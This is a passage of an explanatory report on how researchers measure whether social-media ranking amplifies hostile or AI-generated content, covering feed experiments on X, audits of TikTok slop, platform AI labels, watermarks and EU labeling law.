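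Each volunteer installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts in their For You feed and sent them to the researchers' server. There a language model identified the political posts and scored each by how many of eight attitudes it expressed, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. A post that scored at least 4 counted as hostile. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added extra hostile posts to the feeds of another. Each of these groups had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's order.

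Volunteers who saw fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did. Those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. But both results only just reached statistical significance, and the experiment lasted ten days.

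This study measures the effect of changing how many hostile posts people see, not how much X's own ranking amplifies them. The extension did record the feed as X had arranged it, and hostile posts made up 10.6% of what volunteers saw before the changes. With a different classifier, the extension could hide or add AI-generated posts. Adding them would be harder, because outsiders can't search all of X's posts. Piccardi and colleagues took their extra posts from other volunteers' feeds.

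Researchers can also pay people to change a setting. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the For You feed or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. About three-quarters had been using For You beforehand, and the rest had been using Following.

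Chronological-feed users who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize than those who didn't switch. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

The researchers found that the ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media. They trace the lopsided result partly to whom people followed. After the experiment, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People kept following such accounts after they turned the ranking off. Lum and Lazovich had simulated a similar mechanism, and this experiment found it among real users. The mechanism may also help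 explain why Meta's 2020 experiment found no effect on attitudes, since that experiment only tested turning the ranking off.

The results for switching the ranking on come from about 1,200 people who may not be typical users, because they had turned away from X's default feed. About 85% of all participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, so compliance was also imperfect.

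Other studies compared real users' ranked and chronological feeds without altering them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter users rated tweets from both. Tweets from the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those from the chronological feed, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the other political side. Having users rate the tweets avoids relying on a classifier. This works for anger, which people can recognize, but they may not be able to tell whether an image is AI-generated.

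Small samples are a common problem in studies that rely on volunteers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, an older study, found that Twitter's ranking amplified posts by far-left accounts by 21.8% for the far-left participants who followed them. That estimate is based on only 51 participants and has a confidence interval of 5% to 43%.

### Objections to these experiments

Critics of sock-puppet audits argue that bots don't behave like people. The gaming and food bots liked and rewatched every matching video and followed its creator, which few people do, so a real user's feed probably changes more slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues' bots showed too little preference. After training, they treated every recommended video alike, and the surge of political videos that followed the training faded.

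Morosini and colleagues argue that their agents don't have to imitate people closely, as long as accounts with the same persona follow the same rules. Any quirks of GPT-4o then cancel out when the researchers subtract one group's average from another's. This is a good defense of the tests on age, gender and location, but it doesn't apply to the amplification figures, because the agents' likes influence what X shows them next, as the researchers acknowledge. If GPT-4o liked more angry posts than real users would, X might appear to favor anger more than it does.

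Studies of real users point the same way, which is the best evidence that these results aren't just a product of bot behavior. In Twitter's 2020 holdout experiment, ranking favored the main right-wing party in six of seven countries, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X promoted conservative posts to real users in 2023. Morosini and colleagues reached a similar result with agents in late 2024. The effect sizes aren't comparable because the studies measured different things. Each bot was also a new account, and platforms may treat new accounts differently from those with years of history.

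Platforms also try to remove bots. Ibrahim and colleagues discarded 244 of their 567 attempted runs because suspensions, lost internet connections and other failures had left too few videos. In their account of the project, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, they say they built their own network servers because TikTok might have recognized commercial ones. They left neutral accounts out of New York and Texas because running more phones at once would have raised the risk of detection. After 11 November 2024, TikTok stepped up its bot detection and ended their data collection.

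In contrast, TikTok banned none of Pecher and colleagues' accounts. Still, the accounts that survive are those that look most like people with strong interests, so the neutral accounts that would make the best baseline may be the hardest to keep running. A platform could also detect a bot and quietly show it a different feed. Nothing in these studies suggests this happened, but outsiders would have difficulty ruling it out.

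The data is often old by the time a study appears. Gauthier and colleagues published their study online about two and a half years after the experiment, Morosini and colleagues took about 20 months, and Ibrahim and colleagues took 18. All the experiments on X ended before its recommender changed in January 2026. Pecher and colleagues were much quicker, publishing data from January 2026 in March. Results may not carry over between platforms either. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, a computer simulation study by Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), found that the effect of ranking depended on how a platform connects its users and was largest on a network modeled on TikTok.

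Old figures still show that a method works, and another team can run it again. But the software doesn't last long without maintenance. The team that ran the gaming and food bots warns that its code may stop working as TikTok changes. Auditing a platform over time would require constantly maintaining the software and a steady supply of accounts that the platform failed to detect.

Running bots may also breach a platform's terms of service, and the teams justify this differently. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such terms don't necessarily rule out collecting public data for noncommercial research. Morosini and colleagues cite a 2018 US court decision and worked with a law clinic. Pecher and colleagues rely on Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks. That defence looks weaker because the article concerns risks in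 the EU and their accounts posed as US users. Gauthier and colleagues needed no fake accounts but scraped the lists of accounts that consenting participants followed.

Similar experiments could measure how platforms distribute AI-generated content. For example, the fixed-behaviour design that Morosini and colleagues used could show whether a platform sends more AI-generated posts to accounts with a stated age of 70 than to otherwise identical accounts with a stated age of 20.

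However, the classifiers would have to change, because people who post AI-generated videos often don't mention that a model made them. The TikTok audits judged videos by their descriptions, hashtags or transcripts. On X, Morosini and colleagues classified the text of posts and recorded only whether an image or video was attached. In tests by Pecher and colleagues, GPT-4.1 identified the topic of videos with at least 95% accuracy, because people who make videos about vaccination usually mention vaccines.

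## Counting AI-generated videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube

Several groups have measured how common AI-generated videos have become in certain parts of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube by collecting a sample and judging each video by eye. A few other studies, mostly of X, compare how far AI-made and human-made posts spread. None of these studies compares a ranked feed with a baseline feed, so they measure prevalence, reach or engagement rather than amplification.

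### Search results for 13 hashtags

In June 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, counted AI-generated posts in TikTok and Instagram search results (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*). The researchers chose search over feeds because a feed depends heavily on what its user has watched. They opened new accounts and searched as users in Spain, Germany and Poland would, using 13 hashtags about Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the Pope, health and history, in English and the local languages. They examined the top 30 results for each search.

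Two coders judged every post independently. They saw only the images, without captions, hashtags or AI labels, so that a label couldn't sway them. They disagreed on about 10% of a first sample and, after discussing their disagreements, on about 4% of the rest. Posts that remained uncertain, 3.65% of those on TikTok, didn't count as AI-generated, so the totals are probably a little low.

On TikTok, 344 of 1,410 search results (24%) contained AI-generated images or video. On Instagram, 19 of 690 did (2.8%), although the text of the study gives 4.9%. About three in ten of the TikTok posts counted as AI-generated mixed AI material with other footage. Posts that came up in several searches, as many did, were counted each time. The totals therefore describe what people see when they search, but they can't be used to estimate how many AI videos exist.

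The share depended heavily on the topic. It ranged from 18% to 40% for history, depending on the country and date, and from 3% to 17% for health. In one collection, more than half of the results for the Polish word for "pope" were AI-generated. The Spanish equivalent produced none, partly because *papa* also brought up videos about fathers. The researchers had picked some subjects because AI images of them had already gone viral, so 24% probably overstates the share for TikTok searches in general.

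To explain Instagram's low figure, the researchers suggest that its search may work differently, and that they would have found more AI content if they had looked only at Reels, its short videos.

They found no strong link between AI content and a post's position in TikTok's search results. This is weak evidence that search didn't favor AI videos, because it covers only the order of posts already in the top 30. TikTok users shared the AI posts about 1.15 times as often as the others, which would help them in any ranking that gives weight to shares.

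### Accounts that post AI videos in bulk

The team classified the accounts behind 140 different AI-generated videos on TikTok, and 121 of the videos came from accounts whose ten latest posts all consisted of AI imagery. AI Forensics calls these "agentic AI accounts" and published a second study of them in December 2025. The term suggests automation, which the researchers inferred from how often the accounts posted and how similar the videos were. However, one person with a subscription to a video generator could produce the same pattern at a few posts a day.

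For the second study, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) used TikTok's recommendations to find accounts that post AI videos. They opened a new TikTok account in Italy and watched a few dozen AI videos. Then they scrolled through the For You feed for two hours on each of three days in July and August, watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. They exported the watch history and extracted the 383 accounts that had posted the AI videos. From 13 August to 13 September 2025, a browser visited the profiles of 354 of these accounts every day.

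The study's best-known figures are 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views. The first is the total number of posts on the accounts, 43,798, but the accounts uploaded only 9,898 of them during the month studied. The views almost certainly cover the accounts' whole history too. The ten most-viewed accounts gained about 346 million views that month, and the tenth gained only 14 million. For the month's total to reach 4.5 billion, the other 344 accounts would have needed to average 12 million each, nearly as many as the tenth.

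Posting was uneven. During the month, 205 accounts added videos, 123 added none, and 26 ended with fewer than they started with because TikTok or the owner had deleted some. The busiest account posted 374 videos, about 12 a day, and 11 accounts posted more than 100.

Accounts that posted more got only slightly more views (a correlation of 0.20), and none of the ten busiest accounts was among the ten most viewed. One account uploaded 186 videos that averaged about 2,400 views each, while the most-viewed account gained 98 million views in total. Half of the busiest accounts posted sexualized images of women or girls. The most-viewed accounts mostly featured animals, toddlers and clickbait stories.

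This strategy is workable because costs are low enough for a creator to afford many failures for each hit. The cheapest video model the researchers priced cost $0.08 per second, so 100 ten-second clips would cost about $80. The income is less certain. Only 129 accounts had enough followers for TikTok's payment program, and only 13% of their posts met its other requirements. Some accounts instead promoted health supplements, AI tools or courses.

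The study included accounts whose videos TikTok was already recommending, so the sample left out AI accounts that nobody saw. The 43,798 posts had 4.5 billion views, an average of about 103,000 each, but that average describes relatively successful accounts and is a poor guide to the typical AI video. The researchers also acknowledge that TikTok showed them more of what they watched, which tilted the sample towards sexualized content.

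Counts of successful YouTube channels have the same bias. The *AI Slop Report*, by the video-editing company Kapwing, used data from October 2025 to look for slop among the top 100 trending channels in each country. In South Korea, 11 of the 100 were slop channels, with 8.45 billion views between them. These channels show that slop can attract a huge audience, but a list of trending channels leaves out the slop that fails.

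### Bought and automated engagement

Some of these views may not come from people. During the month of monitoring, 51 of the TikTok accounts lost followers, 19 of them more than 100 each. Stanusch and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have been removing fake followers, but they couldn't confirm it. Their earlier study mentions signs of artificially inflated growth and views on some of YouTube's most-subscribed channels that use AI material. Kapwing also noticed strings of meaningless letters in the comments under a children's counting video and believes they boost its visibility.

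These are only hints. Researchers could run a direct test by posting similar videos, buying views or likes for some of them from a commercial seller, and recording how many the platform removed. Comparing how many further views each group received would show whether fake engagement leads the ranking to recommend a video to real people. Without such a test, it is safer to treat the view counts of these accounts as an upper limit on their human audience.

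### The first 500 videos on a new account

In May 2026, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos in its For You feed. According to Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, 294 of them (59%) were AI slop, although one of the report's headings gives the figure as "one in three". The company had done the same on YouTube in October 2025 and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) were AI-generated.

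Kapwing concludes that TikTok shows new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but it counted the two platforms seven months apart. In those months, YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, and AI video tools improved and spread. The gap may be real, but these counts don't show how large it was at any one time.

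Kapwing counted a TikTok video as slop if it obviously used AI-generated visuals, or if it was a low-quality compilation with a clearly AI-generated script and voice. This definition includes carefully made videos whose visuals are obviously AI-generated, and it can miss realistic AI videos. Kapwing doesn't report that a second person checked the coding. The Next Web points out that the method is subjective and that the company has a commercial interest in human-made video.

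Even trained coders find these judgments difficult. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) had researchers classify 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube using a detailed codebook. For most posts, two people worked independently, and their agreement on the main categories was 0.59 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A single reviewer's count of 294 could easily be off by dozens in either direction.

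A larger problem is that judging the videos may have changed the feed, because the reviewer had to watch each one at least briefly. The feeds of the gaming bots described earlier shifted after an average of only 66 videos. If Kapwing's reviewer spent longer on strange AI clips than on ordinary ones, personalisation could account for much of the 59%. Kapwing doesn't say how long the reviewer watched each video, or whether slop became more common as the count went on.

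*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to request the next 200 videos in an account's feed without telling TikTok whether anyone watched them. The researchers used it to show that accounts personalised to cooking were due to receive far more cooking videos than baseline accounts. An auditor could use the same method to count AI videos in the feeds of many new accounts.

Using many accounts matters because 500 videos from one account are much weaker evidence than 500 independent draws, which would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Each recommendation depends on earlier ones, and a second account might have received a very different mix. The sample is also small compared with ordinary viewing. In *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, 100 TikTok users who donated their viewing histories had watched an average of 332 videos a day,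 so Kapwing's count covers about a day and a half of typical use for those people.

Kapwing also classified 10,742 videos from popular hashtag pages in 20 categories. Slop made up 57.4% of the Kids category, 35% of Science and Education, 33.8% of Health and 33.5% of History, but less than 2% of Fitness, Music and Fashion. Under #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were slop. The summary describes the Kids figure as a share of videos "served to" children, but Kapwing took it from hashtag pages and didn't test a child's account. Nearly a fifth of the full sample came from the Kids category, so an average across all the videos would be skewed toward it.

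The history figure is close to the AI Forensics average from 11 months earlier, about 29% across the three countries and two dates. For health, the AI Forensics average was about 10%. AI-generated health videos may have spread rapidly in those 11 months, but the two groups looked at different pages and used different definitions.

### Do AI-made posts spread further?

The closest thing to a direct comparison of views comes from X, where the Community Notes feature lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. These notes often mention that an image or video is AI-generated. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) uses them to identify 6,024 AI-generated posts among 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. The AI-generated posts received 40% more views on average than the others. Most of this gap reflected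 differences in topic, tone, type of media, follower count and other factors, and adjusting for them reduced it to 12%.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used Community Notes data that runs to January 2026. They counted a post as viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for its month, and then calculated

$$V = \frac{\text{AI-generated share of viral posts}}{\text{AI-generated share of all flagged posts}}$$

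The average V was 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos. AI-generated images were 16.3% of flagged image posts, so a V of 1.56 would mean they were about 25% of the viral ones.

This looks like the amplification formula, but the denominator is AI content's share of flagged posts instead of its share of a baseline feed, which could bias the result. AI-generated images took a median of 11.7 hours to receive their first note, compared with 9.4 hours for real images with false captions. If AI images have to spread further before anyone challenges them, the flagged ones will include too many widely seen posts. The sample also leaves out AI images that nobody recognized and harmless slop, which people have little reason to correct.

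*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compared LinkedIn posts by the same author, which removes many of the differences between accounts. It scored the text of 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with a detector that rates AI's contribution from 0 to 1. A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's others received 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more than one written without AI.

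Ten features of the posts' form accounted for 92% of this advantage. AI-assisted posts were longer, for example, and had fewer links. Ranking could still have had an effect. If LinkedIn shows posts with links to fewer people, AI-assisted posts would benefit from having fewer links. Wu and colleagues measured reactions and comments rather than views, so they couldn't separate what LinkedIn showed people from how people responded.

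No comparison of this kind covers ordinary AI videos on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that the deepfakes (AI-generated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine) they identified had a median of 160,000 views. But they collected posts that the platforms were recommending, so many of the human-made posts in the sample probably had large audiences too.

### From a count to amplification

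A feed that is 59% slop shows amplification only if slop makes up less than 59% of the baseline. The table compares Kapwing's two counts with the uploads baseline, using invented figures for the share of uploads that are slop.

| Assumed slop share of uploads | Amplification on TikTok (58.8% of feed) | Amplification on YouTube (20.8% of feed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +488% | +108% |
| 20% | +194% | +4% |
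| 40% | +47% | −48% |
| 60% | −2% | −65% |
| 80% | −27% | −74% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is right. TikTok has published a total for videos it has labeled as AI-generated, but that total doesn't show what share of uploads are slop. Kapwing wrote that only Google could say whether YouTube's algorithm or the volume of uploads explained its result. The hashtag pages don't show the share of slop either, because TikTok chooses which videos to feature on them.

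Donated viewing histories would at least replace the single test account with real users. The 100 histories in *SILC* each listed every video a person had seen over about six months, with a median of 46,600 different videos. The study didn't classify videos by whether AI had made them, but coders could judge a random 200 from each history to estimate the AI-generated share of what these people watched.

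They would have to work quickly, because a count made months later would miss much of what users had seen. By the time the *SILC* researchers looked up the 3.9 million videos in the histories, they could get details for only 2.65 million, partly because many had been deleted or removed. AI videos may disappear faster than most. Of the 383 accounts that AI Forensics identified in the summer of 2025, 68 were inaccessible by mid-November, including one that had posted fake news reports and collected more than 85 million views.

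AI videos are more than a fringe phenomenon on TikTok. By mid-2025 they made up a quarter or more of the top search results in some subjects, and most came from accounts that post little else. But Kapwing's 59% doesn't show that the average TikTok user sees that much slop, and it isn't evidence that TikTok favors slop over other videos. The studies of X and LinkedIn make a modest advantage for some AI-made posts plausible, though it could come from the posts' subjects and format rather than from ranking that favors AI.

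## Labels and watermarks: how AI-generated content is made countable

Researchers who judge videos by eye can get through thousands of posts at most. Provenance marking, meaning metadata, watermarks or visible labels that identify an item as AI-made, could let software count AI-generated posts by the million. It could also supply the AI-generated share of uploads, which is missing from the counts above. But a mark helps with counting only if it gets from the generator to the platform, and outsiders can count only what the platform shows them.

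### How a mark becomes a label

AI tools may attach metadata to the files they make. The main industry standard for this metadata is Content Credentials, a digitally signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed since. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the standard. CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* explains that the record can name the software or camera, the date and the organization that issued the credentials. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot or screen recording makes a new file without it.

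The tool may also have added an invisible watermark, a pattern in the image or sound itself that software can detect. This is harder to remove, but usually only the company that made the watermark, or its partners, can read it. Google has one called SynthID. In November 2025, TikTok announced a watermark that only TikTok can read (*More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content*). An outside auditor can't use a watermark like this without the company's help.

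When a user uploads a video, the platform typically compresses it into a new file, and the metadata is lost unless the platform preserves it. TikTok planned to add its own watermark to videos uploaded with Content Credentials, so that it could still recognize them after someone downloaded, edited and reposted them.

The platform then has to check for the mark and decide whether to show a label. Andy Parsons, who runs content authenticity at the software company Adobe, told the online publication Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. So a platform may have a fuller count of AI-generated posts than anyone could compile from its public pages. X's ranking software, for instance, has an internal "slop" score.

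Two other sources of labels don't depend on the generator. One is the uploader. TikTok requires people to label realistic AI-generated content but also accepts a hashtag, a sticker or a line in the caption, according to Stanusch and colleagues. A count of official labels misses these disclosures. Meta requires a label on photorealistic video and realistic audio but not on still images. Instagram also introduced optional AI tags for creators, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*.

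The other source is a classifier, a model that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. It can detect videos from tools that add no marks and from people who don't disclose that they used AI, but it can also mistake real footage for AI. TikTok uses classifiers but has not published an error rate with its totals.

AI may have made only part of a labeled item. Instagram's wording, that content "may have been modified with AI", could apply to a real photograph that was retouched. Meta moves the label into the post's menu if AI only edited the item. A count of every "AI info" label would therefore include some posts that are mostly human-made.

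### Where the chain breaks

Indicator ran the most direct tests of this system. For its first audit, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. The companies that responded didn't dispute the findings and said labeling would improve.

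The second audit followed in March 2026. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an Indicator reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

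Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the news industry standards body IPTC. Meta did not appear to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67%, which is what a platform would score if it labeled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, and if each company's tools supplied about a third of the test posts.

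Instagram recognized some images from Meta AI, so Meta seems to have another way of identifying its own output. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) mentions a research demo of a tool for checking whether an image came from Meta AI. Meta's method doesn't help the other platforms unless they can use the same signal.

The OpenAI result suggests that the technology works when the generator adds a mark and the platform reads and shows it. Most of the failures Indicator found therefore look like implementation problems. But all the tools Indicator used in March came from large companies that have promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive can use a generator that adds no mark, so the audits probably overstate how much deceptive AI-generated content platforms label automatically.

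Studies of posts by other people give different figures, partly because some uploaders disclose their use of AI. In the June 2025 searches described earlier, Stanusch and colleagues found labels on about half of the AI-generated posts on TikTok and on 23% of those on Instagram (three of 13 posts). Instagram showed AI labels only in its app, often behind an extra click, so an auditor collecting the same posts from its website would have found none.

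Labels are less common on misleading material. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), a study of misinformation across several platforms, found visible marks on only 16.5% of AI-generated false or misleading content. The unlabeled content included videos of AI avatars posing as doctors. People who post such videos have a reason not to disclose how they made them.

### What the law requires

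Until 2026, most labeling in the European Union depended on companies' promises. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) describes a "grand bargain" in which developers may build general-purpose generators but must invest in ways for people to recognize the output. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts this bargain into law.

Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for all systems, but in July the EU amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), generators that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, while older ones had until 2 December 2026. Both deadlines have now passed.

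The rest of Article 50 kept its original start date of 2 August. It requires deployers (people and organizations that use AI systems professionally) to clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. People must also be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

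Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in final form on 10 June 2026. The code has one section for providers and one for deployers. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the providers that signed. These providers commit to several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission says in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code.

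Using several layers makes sense because each fails in different circumstances. Text is the hardest to mark, since copying and pasting discards any metadata, and a short post may contain too few words for a statistical watermark to be detected reliably. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text written by its model Claude.

Article 50 applies to those who make and use generators, not to platforms that merely distribute the output. The DSA covers distribution, but more narrowly. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce systemic risks. The markings are for any image, audio or video that resembles real people, places or events and "falsely appears to a person to be authentic or truthful". The article also lists an easy way for users to indicate such content. Because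 these are only some of the possible measures, a platform can argue that it has dealt with the risk in another way.

The two laws leave a gap for content such as an AI-generated cartoon of a cat driving a bus. The company behind the generator must put a machine-readable mark in the file, but neither law requires the platform to label the video, because nobody would mistake it for real footage. Much AI slop is like this, so even with full compliance, outsiders could not count slop from visible labels. The platform could count it by reading the marks, but neither provision requires it to publish the count.

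Indicator's audits predate these deadlines, so they measured mostly voluntary labeling. The law could quickly raise the number of labels without any change in what people post. FEDIL notes that content published before the rules applied does not have to be labeled retroactively. An auditor who compared the number of labeled posts in July 2026 and January 2027 might therefore mistake better marking for an increase in AI-generated content.

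### TikTok's totals

TikTok has published more figures on its labels than most platforms, but the figures cover different periods and areas. In November 2025, it reported a running total of over 1.3 billion labeled videos. C2PA (2026) put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content when TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found a figure of only 75.7 million in TikTok's latest DSA risk assessment.

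TikTok also reports under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) has figures for the first half of 2025, and TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) has figures for the second half.

| Period | Area | Labeled items | How the labels were added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 30 EU and EEA countries | About 14.2 million | 8.7 million by creators, 5.5 million automatically |
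| July to December 2025 | EU | 32.5 million | Creators and automatic labels combined |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | Not stated, presumably the EU | 75.7 million | About 70% automatically |
| Up to November 2025 | Worldwide | Over 1.3 billion | All methods |
| Up to July 2026 | Worldwide | Over 3 billion | All methods |

The two worldwide figures are running totals since TikTok began labeling, so neither shows how much TikTok labeled in any one year. The difference between them is about 1.7 billion items over 250 days, or nearly 7 million a day. The EU figure of 75.7 million averages about 207,000 a day. That is 3% of the worldwide rate, well below the EU's likely share of TikTok's users. The periods overlap only partly, and Europeans may post less AI content than others. TikTok may also count differently in the two places, for example by including photo posts in only one total.

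The European figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If half of the 14.2 million labels in early 2025 were added between April and June, then TikTok added about 40 million from April to the end of December. It would have had to add the remaining 36 million between January and March 2026, more than in the previous six months. Labeling may have sped up that much, or the two reports may use different definitions.

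Most of the growth came from automatic labels. If the figures cover roughly the same countries, creators labeled about 23 million videos in the year to March 2026, only about 30% above their early 2025 pace. Automatic labels rose to about 53 million, nearly five times their earlier pace. The totals don't show whether people posted far more AI videos without disclosing them or TikTok became better at finding them.

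These totals can't be converted into shares because TikTok doesn't publish the number of all videos posted in the same period and area. The 75.7 million would be 7.6% of videos if people in the EU posted 1 billion that year, and 1.5% if they posted 5 billion. Scott and Jahangir add that it was unclear whether the figure covered all the synthetic content on the platform. It almost certainly didn't, since the audits of TikTok suggest that only a third to a half of AI videos were labeled. If that is right and no labels were wrong, the real number of AI videos would be between about 150 million and 230 million.

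The totals also leave out views, which matter more than upload counts in an audit of amplification. TikTok can match views to uploads. Its March 2026 report gives 513 million views by people in the EU for videos that TikTok removed under its rules on edited and AI-generated media, but no view count for the 32.5 million videos that it labeled and left up.

### Correcting for missing labels

Incomplete labels are still useful to an auditor who knows how incomplete they are. Two numbers describe this. Sensitivity is the proportion of AI-generated posts that have a label, and specificity is the proportion of other posts that correctly have none. The share of posts with a label is then

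$$\text{observed share} = \text{true share} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true share}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

The first part counts correctly labeled AI posts, and the second counts human-made posts with a mistaken label. Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

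Suppose that 20% of a feed is AI-generated, that labels appear on 30% of those posts, and that no human-made post has a label. The observed share is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. The formula gives the true share, (0.06 + 1 − 1) / (0.30 + 1 − 1) = 0.20.

A few mistaken labels have little effect on the estimate when 20% of a feed is AI-generated, but a large effect when AI content is rare. If 1% of human-made posts were labeled by mistake, the observed share in the 20% feed would be 6.8%, and an auditor who assumed there were no such mistakes would estimate 23%. In a feed that was only 1% AI-generated, the same auditor would observe 1.3% and estimate 4.3%, more than four times the true share.

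The next table shows what the formula gives for Indicator's March 2026 results if 5% of posts in a feed on each platform have a label and every label is correct.

| Platform | AI test posts that received a label | True share if 5% of the feed has a label |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 7.5% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 7.5% |
| YouTube | About 50% | About 10% |
| TikTok | About 33% | About 15% |
| Instagram | 14% | 35% |

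Five feeds with identical label counts could thus contain very different amounts of AI content. The Instagram estimate is the least certain. With 15 labels on 105 images, the labeling rate could be about 9% to 22%, so the true share of AI content could be 23% to 56%.

Missing labels do not distort measurements of amplification if the same proportion of AI posts lacks a label in each feed. If 12% of the ranked feed and 8% of the chronological feed are AI-generated, and labels appear on 30% of AI posts in each, the observed shares are 3.6% and 2.4%. The ranked feed's observed share is still 50% higher than the chronological feed's, which matches the true difference.

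An audit can mismeasure amplification when a larger share of AI posts is labeled in one feed than in the other. Suppose both feeds are 20% AI-generated, so there is no amplification. If labels appear on 30% of AI posts in the chronological feed and 45% of those in the ranked feed, the observed shares are 6% and 9%, and the auditor reports a false amplification of +50%. Unequal labeling can also hide real amplification. If the ranked feed is 12% AI-generated with 30% of those posts labeled, and the chronological feed is 8% AI-generated with 45% labeled, both have an observed share of 3.6%.

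The share of AI posts that are labeled is likely to differ between feeds. Indicator found that labeling depends on the generator and the uploading device, and posts from accounts a person follows may come from different tools than posts that ranking picks from strangers. Misleading content is also rarely labeled, so a feed that shows more fake doctors than another will have a smaller share of its AI posts labeled.

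In November 2025, TikTok announced a test of a control that lets people choose to see more or less AI-generated content in their For You feeds. If the control works only on videos that TikTok has identified as AI-generated, people who ask for less will see fewer of those but will still see AI videos that TikTok has missed. A smaller proportion of the AI posts left in their feeds would then be labeled, and the feeds would seem to contain less AI-generated content than they do.

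Labels could also distort the comparison if they put viewers off, since videos that people skip rank lower. The evidence so far suggests that this effect is small. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* cites two 2025 studies in which labels made little or no difference to how people engaged with posts, or said they would. This helps auditors who want to use labels for measurement, though it also suggests that labels do little to discourage slop.

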